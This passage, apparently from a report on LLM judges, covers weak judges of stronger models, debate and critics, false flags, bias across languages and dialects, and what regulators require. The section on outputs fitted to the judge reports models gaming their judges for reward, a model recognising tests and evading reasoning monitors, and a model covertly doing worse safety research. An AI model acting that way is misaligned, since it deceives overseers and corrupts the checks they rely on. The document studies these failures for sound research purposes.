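The judges cut the overall error to about a fifth, but the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The baseline is also easy to beat because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. A forecast that extended the recent trend would probably do better.

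The error didn't grow as the new models moved further ahead of the best older one. In a separate coding test, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge couldn't see their reasoning. The way the judge gave its verdict also mattered, because when older models graded one solution at a time on a ten-point scale, the overall error was 1.01, not much better than the baseline.

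The method was much less reliable over a longer period. In maths and science, where the researchers could repeat the test back to early 2024, the judge did no better than the baseline in four of ten results. The worst failure came in early 2025, when developers released many of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In maths, the mean squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three others. The judge had underestimated every reasoning model by two to three units, about as much as the average model improved between late 2024 and late 2025. It had learned what a capable solution looks like from older models, and the new models didn't fit that pattern. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error, though this could be due to chance.

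Even when the method works, the judge isn't necessarily checking the solutions. On one physics question, the newer model GLM-5.2 gave the right answer but made a false statement along the way. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, preferred this solution to one from the smaller gpt-oss-20b in both presentation orders because it contained an explicit derivation. None of the judge's explanations mentioned the mistake. The judge was recognising signs of a stronger model, and it didn't have to catch wrong answers because an answer key had already removed them.

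Judges that do have to make that distinction can struggle with newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models as judges, using three methods for each. The judges learned from pairs of correct and incorrect answers to olympiad-style maths problems. The answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The researchers then tested the judges on answers from mostly newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

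All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training the judges on those answers instead improved their accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Part of the problem was therefore that the judges were unfamiliar with the new answers, which retraining can fix. The accuracy losses are small enough that an old judge could still rank models that are far apart, but they are as large as many of the gaps between leading models.

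### Giving a weak judge a critic

A judge that can't find a mistake may still recognise it when someone points it out. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of weak LLMs as judges of debates between stronger ones, and covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. Other researchers had already found that debate helps when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see. The 2024 study found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer the question directly.

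Later work helps explain when debate is useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* paired five judges with stronger models. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version in which only the proposer made its case, and scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

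The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. One judge that improved, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was judging, solved 62.5%. In all three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions or recognise them with fewer false alarms.

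In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judges also mostly stopped checking for themselves. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20b worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise tended to summarise what the critic had said. The researchers recommend measuring beforehand whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They treat these two conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

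A single critique produced almost all of the benefit of debate, and further rounds made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

Results with more ordinary factual questions are less encouraging for LLM judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate.

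Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser arguing for one of the statements did not help them. The LLM judge GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. In most settings, the LLM judges didn't improve as people did. The comparison is not entirely even, because these two models could already answer most of the questions correctly and had less room to improve.

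Adding more LLM judges didn't significantly improve accuracy either. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A team that adds a critic or a panel to a weak judge needs to test the combined system, because the addition can make the verdicts worse.

### When a model's outputs fit the judge

All these arguments assume that the model under test is not producing outputs fitted to the judge. Outputs can become fitted to the judge if a developer trains a model on the judge's scores, or repeatedly changes a prompt and keeps whichever version the judge scores highest. This process rewards outputs that exploit the judge's mistakes, so those mistakes are no longer a fixed flaw in the measurement. An answer can appear to satisfy a rubric without doing so, and a solution can imitate the signs of a more capable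 model. A rising score may mean only that the model has become better at producing outputs which that judge scores highly.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve maths problems, using the verdicts of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The judge stayed the same throughout training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model solved slightly fewer than that at first, but soon solved more than the judge could.

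The researchers kept an answer key out of the training and used it only for measurement. As training went on, the judge's scores kept rising while its verdicts became less closely related to the truth. The model's real accuracy peaked and then fell. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the model was still improving.

The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when training included a critic, a second copy of the model that argued against each solution and was rewarded when the judge rejected it. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but another round of debate made up for this.

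The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also limited how well the critic could explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers act to prevent it.

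A developer can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by keeping the judge used for the final evaluation out of training and development. Different judges often make the same mistakes, and a model that has learned to persuade one may persuade another. Comparing the judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts on the model's latest outputs is a more direct test. In the maths experiment, a check done before training would not have revealed the problem.

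A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if no one has trained it against the judge. Kaplan cites a case from Anthropic's 2026 system card, or safety-test report, for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a formal assessment of the model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

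The same month, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. This shows that a current model can do poor work that automated monitoring fails to catch. It isn't evidence that the model had adapted to a particular judge, because OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

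## Rare failures and errors that differ between groups

A judge that agrees with experts on 98% of outputs can still be unsuitable. If harmful outputs are rare, most of its warnings may be false. If missing a dangerous output does far more harm than a false alarm, the most accurate judge may not be the best one. If a judge's mistakes mainly affect one group of people, its scores can show a false difference between groups or hide a real one.

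### When most flags are false

Suppose a chatbot gives one harmful answer in 1,000, and a judge flags 95% of the harmful answers and 2% of the rest. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 answers.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 95 out of 2,093 here, or 4.5%, so a reviewer has to read about 22 flagged answers to find each harmful one. The agreement rate is 98%, but a judge that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

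In the notation used earlier, b is the share of outputs that are sound, q is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and 1 − p is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = (1 − b)q / ((1 − b)q + b(1 − p))

When b is close to 1, precision depends mostly on the rate of false flags. Catching every harmful answer would raise precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%. For half the flags to be right, the judge would have to wrongly flag only about one sound answer in 1,000, instead of one in 50.

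Experts would have to check about 3,000 sound answers and find no false flags to be 95% confident that the false-flag rate is below 0.1%. Measuring q is even harder, because a random sample of 1,000 answers contains only one harmful answer on average.

The flag rate is also a poor measure of harm. In the example it is 2.09%, about 20 times the true rate. If an update halved the number of harmful answers, the flag rate would fall only to 2.05%, a change that random variation could easily hide.

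### Flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, whose AI tools are popular with teachers, uses LLM judges, which it calls evaluators. Each one looks for a single fault, such as a mishandled sign of distress, a false claim or an answer that does the pupil's work. Staff review the flags to decide whether to change the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second LLM re-examined 140,000 failures flagged over six months and did not confirm 94% of them. When a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to establish that only the measurement had changed.

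The team revised 21 evaluators, choosing a judge model for each and rewriting most of the rubrics so that only clear, serious faults count. One evaluator had flagged excessive praise whenever it found three complimentary phrases close together. The new rubric requires at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching. For 16 evaluators, the team also ran the judge three to five times on each answer and flagged the answer only if every run did.

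The table shows the results on 2,482 synthetic test cases.

| | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 4,002 | 24 | 0.6% |
| After | 88 | 43 | 48.9% |

The new rubrics probably contributed most. Increasing the number of runs from one to three reduced flags by only about 40% on average for three of the most important evaluators. If false flags had been independent from run to run, the reduction would have been far larger, so the judge was mostly repeating its mistakes.

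The 49% precision also overstates the evaluators' performance, because 30 of the 43 correct flags were for answers that had been cut off or were badly formed. Of the other 58 flags, only 13 (22%) were right. The team tuned the evaluators on the same test cases, so precision could be lower on new ones. The team also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, so the two precision figures are not strictly comparable.

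To check that the evaluators still caught serious faults, the team wrote another 570 synthetic cases, 12 to 79 per evaluator, each with an obvious fault. The revised evaluators flagged all of them. Before the changes, the evaluators had caught between 73% and 100%. During development, the team used this check to reject a version of the student-safety rubric that passed an answer dealing with a pupil's schoolwork but ignoring the pupil's obvious distress.

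The check can't show what share of real failures the evaluators catch. The team left out borderline cases and, for most categories, cases on which people and LLM judges disagreed, so the perfect score partly results from the choice of cases. Even for obvious faults, catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

Requiring every run to agree also makes subtle failures easier to miss. If each of five runs had an independent 80% chance of flagging a failure, all five would flag it only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because the flags only guide product decisions and the company has separate real-time moderation. They say the rule would not suit front-line moderation.

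### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy weights a missed failure and a false flag equally. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on whether chatbots' answers respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of the researchers, with backgrounds in fields such as human rights and ethics, labelled the answers, and LLM judges then marked 3,356 of them. The table shows three judges that had seen four worked examples. The last two columns total each judge's mistakes using invented weights, with one type of mistake counting for 10 points and the other for 1.

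| Judge | Accuracy | Violations missed | Sound answers flagged | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a false flag costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.7% | 129 | 215 | 1,505 | 2,279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.5% | 206 | 145 | 2,205 | 1,656 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88.3% | 258 | 135 | 2,715 | 1,608 |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are almost equally accurate, but Gemini misses 60% more violations. GPT-4o-mini is clearly the best choice if missing a violation is worse than raising a false flag. Grok is the least accurate of the three, but it is the best choice if false flags are worse.

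The choice also depends on how common violations are. About a third of these answers were violations, because the researchers wrote the questions to provoke them. Suppose only 1% of answers were violations and the judges' error rates stayed the same. In 10,000 answers, GPT-4o-mini would miss about 12 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag 943 sound answers, while Gemini would miss 19 and wrongly flag 636. GPT-4o-mini would then be the better choice only if a miss did more than about 44 times as much harm as a false flag.

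The prompt can also shift the balance between false flags and misses. Adding the four examples cut GPT-4o-mini's false flags from 252 to 215 but raised its misses from 112 to 129. A team therefore needs to decide how serious each kind of error is before it tunes the prompt, or it may reduce the less serious kind while increasing the more serious one.

A judge can get a good summary score while missing most violations. With a minimal prompt, the Qatari model Fanar had a weighted F1 score of 0.84. This score combines precision and the share of cases caught, calculated separately for sound answers and violations, with more weight on the more common group. Most of the answers were sound, so Fanar scored well despite flagging only 128 of the 406 violations it judged. Its safety filter also blocked many requests, especially those containing violations, so it caught about 12% of all 1,098 violations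 in the test.

Some types of failure may also do more harm than others. In medical advice, a missing warning could be worse than a clumsy explanation. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tested seven judges on 139 hard pairs of answers, one good and one subtly flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate judge overall, picked the good answer in 76% of all pairs but in only 37% of those where the flaw was an omission. Llama 3.3 70B did best on omissions, at 57%. Guessing would score 50%, and only 30 pairs involved omissions, so there is little evidence that any of the judges could reliably detect a subtle omission.

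### How a judge can invent or hide a disparity

Suppose a chatbot serves two groups of people, and 5% of its answers to each group are failures. A judge catches 90% of the failures in both groups, but it wrongly flags 2% of the sound answers to group A and 8% of those to group B. The failure rates it reports are

Group A: (0.05 × 0.90) + (0.95 × 0.02) = 6.4%

Group B: (0.05 × 0.90) + (0.95 × 0.08) = 12.1%

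Judged by these verdicts, the chatbot appears to fail group B almost twice as often as group A, although it treats both groups equally well. If the verdicts decided which answers people received, group B would also lose four times as large a share of its good answers as group A. Yet the judge's overall agreement rate would still be 97% if group B received a tenth of all the answers.

The same mechanism can hide a real disparity. Suppose the chatbot fails group A 5% of the time and group B 10% of the time. The judge wrongly flags 2% of sound answers in each group, but it catches 90% of the failures in group A and only 46% of those in group B. The measured failure rate is then 6.4% for both groups.

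To detect either problem, experts have to score enough outputs from each group to estimate both of the judge's error rates. At a 5% failure rate, 200 outputs from one group are too few, because they contain only about 10 failures. If the judge catches nine of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%.

### Languages

The clearest evidence that judges' errors differ between languages comes from a joint exercise by government AI institutes and offices. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages. An LLM judge and human annotators both decided whether each response was acceptable, and they disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages,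 including English and Kiswahili, they disagreed on at most 5%.

The judge's most common mistake was to pass a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one case, someone had a lock of another person's hair and asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The response explained what such a test needs and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

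These errors are large compared with what the exercise was measuring. According to the human annotators, the models' safety in other languages was within about 10 to 15 points of their safety in English. A judge that is wrong on 15% to 19% of responses in one language could create or hide a gap of that size. Some of the variation may come from the annotators, since different institutes handled different languages and most languages had few reviewers.

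Other studies found anything from good agreement to almost none. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority vote of three LLM judges matched human labels on about 94% of responses, averaged over several languages, though an average can hide low agreement in one language. *IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge safety in 12 South Asian languages and found a kappa of about 0.64 between its judgments and those of bilingual human reviewers.

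*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges' verdicts in English with their verdicts in other languages. On one maths dataset, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts in Telugu and English agreed no better than chance (kappa 0.002). Subtle harms may be especially difficult for LLMs to judge. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a test in 28 languages in which LLM evaluators struggled to recognise microaggressions and bias.

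Researchers have done much less work on languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual evaluation. Such languages made up at least half of the languages tested in only eight of those papers.

### A writer's first language

Scores can also depend on a writer's first language when everyone writes in English. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of Gemma 3 27B, trained on 480 scored essays, to mark 12,100 others from the TOEFL English test. The writers had 11 first languages, and trained human raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band.

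The model agreed with the human bands at a similar rate for every language, from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers. But its errors went in different directions for different groups, which an evaluator who compared only these rates would have missed. The model gave a higher band to 52% of the essays by speakers of European languages that human raters had placed in the low band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. It kept 86% of the high-band essays by German speakers in that band, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

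Within each band, the European group averaged 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on the model's five-point scale. The mix of first languages in the training essays did not explain the gap. Some of it may reflect real differences in quality, because the bands are wide and German speakers' essays may cluster nearer the top of each one. The model was trained specifically to score human writing, whereas an LLM judge is a general model prompted to judge AI outputs, so the result shows a risk for LLM judges but does not measure its size.

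### Dialects and demographic labels

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in Standard American English. The models rated the tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness. All three generally gave the Standard American English versions higher ratings on positive traits and lower ratings on negative ones.

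The gap usually grew when a model saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger than when it rated the tweets separately, though some Llama models did not show a consistent increase. This matters for evaluation because pairwise comparison is a standard way to rank models. Telling the models to be fair reduced the bias in many cases, but not reliably. However, the models were rating stereotyped traits, so the experiment doesn't show how much a dialect would change a score for accuracy.

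*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence closer to judging because it tested reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train chatbots. On average, these models matched human preferences 4% less often for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English. One possible cause is that language models generally prefer standard forms. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested preferred Standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English.

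*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested explicit labels by giving six judges pairs of answers or stories with invented details about who wrote them. It then swapped the details and measured how much the judges' choices changed. Gender and ethnicity labels had small and inconsistent effects, never more than 8 percentage points, and much of this could be chance because each test used only 100 pairs. But judges tended to favour writers described as older or educated. On stories, the education label shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 8.

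The judges' explanations rarely mentioned these labels. For stories, no explanation from any of the six judges mentioned the author's age, even though that label shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 29 points. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore an unreliable way to look for bias.

A judge can be unfair to a group even if a label like "Black" or "female" has only a small effect on its scores. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), different signals of the same identity had only partly overlapping effects on models' advice. A judge's scores might change with a user's dialect but not with an explicit label, so an evaluator should test the signals that real users' messages contain.

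A judge's strictness can also depend on who a text is about. *Rating the Raters* (2026) examined how readily LLMs label comments about different groups as hateful. It found a statistically significant shift in the model's threshold for 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group.

### Human raters are biased too

Replacing an LLM judge with people might not remove the bias. *Rating the Raters* cites earlier evidence that people label comments differently when the comments are about a group they identify with. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, found large differences between individual annotators. In its main phase, six annotators each labelled between 16% and 37% of comments as anti-immigrant. The strictest annotator's rate was about 40 percentage points above the others' on comments about welfare and economic competition, but within a few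 points of theirs on clear-cut comments.

Those gaps are larger than most of the differences between languages in the government exercise. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were different and one study measured disagreement among people while the other measured it between people and a judge. Still, it is enough to reject the idea that a single human rater is a neutral standard.

The stronger case for human raters is that an organisation can use several of them. If one is unusually strict about one topic and another about a different topic, their errors partly cancel out. Each of the TOEFL essays had at least two raters, and a third when the first two scores were more than a point apart. An LLM judge applies the same tendencies to every output, and different models on a panel often make the same mistakes.

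Human errors don't cancel out if all the raters share them. If every expert marks down a dialect, the ground-truth scores will contain that bias, and a judge that reproduces it will appear accurate. Gayed's comparison has the same limit because it shows how the model differs from the human raters, not which is fairer. Vij and colleagues recommend using annotators with different backgrounds, having them check each other's work, and giving them clearer rules for borderline cases. Their own annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

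## What law and regulators require of an evaluation

A company that uses an LLM to score a medical chatbot's answers before releasing the chatbot has to show that the chatbot is safe, and the LLM's scores are part of its evidence. If an employer uses the same LLM, with a similar prompt, to score job applicants' interview answers, the law regulates the LLM itself because the employer is using it to decide about people.

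### Scoring a system or deciding about a person

Only the company uses an LLM judge in the strict sense, because its LLM scores an AI system's outputs. The rules here mostly concern the system being tested. They require evidence that the system works, and the judge matters only as a source of that evidence. The employer's LLM must instead meet rules on automated decisions, which cover matters such as discrimination and the right to human review.

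An LLM judge that scores a model's output can also end up making decisions about people. Suppose one model drafts replies to loan applications, and a judge checks each draft and sends out the ones it passes. An applicant's loan then depends on the judge's verdict, so the rules for evaluating models and the rules for decisions about people both matter.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Having an employee sign off each verdict may not be enough to avoid this rule. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if lenders rely heavily on the score.

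### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and systems that are part of products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. An LLM that scores job applicants would normally be high-risk. A judge that only scores another system's test answers in a laboratory would not be, although the system it scores might be.

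The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them through an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

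Under Article 9, the provider (usually the system's developer) must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act does not prescribe how to measure accuracy. The declared figure is an absolute score, so if it comes from an LLM judge, it includes the judge's bias.

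Under Article 10, test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. If a judge supplies the labels in a test set, its mistakes become errors in that data. The technical documentation must cover the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Measuring this can require sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

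Article 14 requires human oversight of the system in use. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it automatically, and override it. The article does not require human graders, so a provider could meet it after scoring every test answer with an LLM. If the judge is part of the system, as in the loan example, the overseers must also be able to override the judge.

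Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, most stand-alone systems need only an internal check by the provider. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need it under other laws. The Act therefore doesn't generally require an independent check of a judge that supplied the evidence for a hiring or credit system. It does require test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, including reports of the judge's results.

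### US guidance for banks

From 2011, the main US guidance on the risks of using models in banking was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

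A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore doesn't cover an LLM judge or a chatbot that the judge scores, and banks have to choose controls for both through their own risk management. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about these systems.

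A judge could still affect a model that the guidance does cover. If a bank uses a judge to label customer complaints and then trains an ordinary statistical model on the labels, the guidance applies to that model, including the quality of its training data.

LLM judges are outside the guidance's scope, but it is a good description of how to check one. It recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the organisation to get things changed. Validation should normally come before a model's first use. Part of validation is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. For a judge, the equivalent is comparing its verdicts with ground-truth scores. The guidance recommends the same kind of check for models that rely heavily on expert judgement, so the experts' accuracy is tested too.

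Under the guidance, even a sound model can be risky if a bank misapplies it, and using it for a new purpose calls for further analysis. A bank that had validated a judge for spotting rude replies would need to check it again before using it to score investment advice. Banks should also consider whether several models depend on the same data or assumptions and could fail together. A chatbot and a judge built on similar models are one example. A bank should also specify which individuals are responsible for development, validation and monitoring.

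### The FDA and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI products that count as medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on plans that describe how a manufacturer will modify an AI-enabled device and assess the modifications. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that this guidance calls for justified reference standards and test data kept separate from development, but sets no validation thresholds for LLM judges.

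In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance, marked as not for implementation, on AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle. The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, its main expectations are that developers validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor the device after release.

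The FDA text that deals most directly with LLM judges, an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, has the least legal weight. The web page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and does not set expectations for evidence. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments.

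In its discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, the FDA says that the expert adjudicators who score a device's outputs should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. These expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", according to the passage quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved. A manufacturer whose device runs on an OpenAI model would presumably struggle to defend using another OpenAI model as the judge. A different company's model might meet the expectations, although the two models could still make the same mistakes.

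Innolitics also advises manufacturers to validate the judge on a sample that people have scored, which is sensible but appears to be its own advice rather than the FDA's. It also suggests having people label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, training an LLM judge on them and leaving the rest to the judge. This is more doubtful because, by the earlier formula for the sample efficiency factor, a tenfold saving in labels without further assumptions needs a ρ² of at least 0.90. For a device that is right 90% of the time, the judge would have to classify about 99% of the correct outputs and 99% of the wrong ones correctly.

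The discussion paper matches the amount of evidence to the device's risk, which depends on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk. Manufacturers would set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance. Possible tests include repeated runs, paraphrased inputs, and comparisons across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy. The FDA is considering a further step, clinical confirmation, which could range from testing the device on past patients' data to running a prospective study.

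Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper does not explain how manufacturers should set the acceptance criteria. This matters for LLM judges too, because how much judge error is tolerable depends on how good the device has to be. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical AI agents, offers the FDA practical suggestions, including rubrics fixed in advance, repeated runs and confidence intervals.

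Who should answer for the results is also unsettled. Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), reads the FDA's paper as making the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, even if another company built the underlying model. A judge that screens each answer before a patient sees it would be part of that device. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold the makers responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools.

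Neither the discussion paper nor the guidance on change plans covers a judge that selects changes to a device. Suppose a judge compares two versions of a clinical chatbot and the manufacturer releases the winner. Every patient then gets the version the judge preferred, even though none of its verdicts concerned a particular patient. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such change made under an authorised plan. The paper says the proposal's benefits and feasibility still need testing.

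### A hiring law in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. It applies when the employer relies heavily on the result, for example by giving it more weight than any other criterion. The law could cover an LLM that ranks applicants, but not an LLM judge that scores a recruitment chatbot's answers in a test.

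An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio.

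An impact ratio can show a disparity between groups, but it doesn't measure judge bias. The auditor doesn't have to check whether any of the scores are right, and a tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1. The audit therefore can't show whether the tool's mistakes caused a disparity.

### What the rules require of evidence

The table compares the four sets of rules. Entries with an asterisk come only from the FDA's discussion paper.

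| | EU AI Act | US bank guidance | FDA | New York City law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known error | Declared accuracy | Comparison with real outcomes | Acceptance criteria set in advance* | Not required |
| Independent validation | Only for some systems | Objective experts with enough independence | Independent adjudicators* | Independent auditor |
| Traceability | Test logs and technical documentation | Documentation and a list of models | Written plan for changes | Published audit summary |
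| Reproducibility | Consistent performance | Not mentioned | Repeated runs* | Not required |
| Results by subgroup | Accuracy for intended groups | Not mentioned | Demographics, dialects, literacy* | Sex, race and ethnicity |
| Responsible person | Signatures on test reports | Individuals responsible for each activity | Manufacturer | Employer |

None of these texts approves or forbids LLM judges, and only the FDA's discussion paper mentions them. A company that uses an LLM judge has to show that evidence from the judge has the properties in the table, as far as the relevant rules require them.

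A high agreement rate is not enough for this, because it doesn't show which way the judge is biased or how well the judge performs on each group.

### When the vendor changes the judge

Many judges are hosted models, which a vendor runs on its own computers and can update or withdraw. Approval of a medical device can take months, so the judge might change in the meantime.

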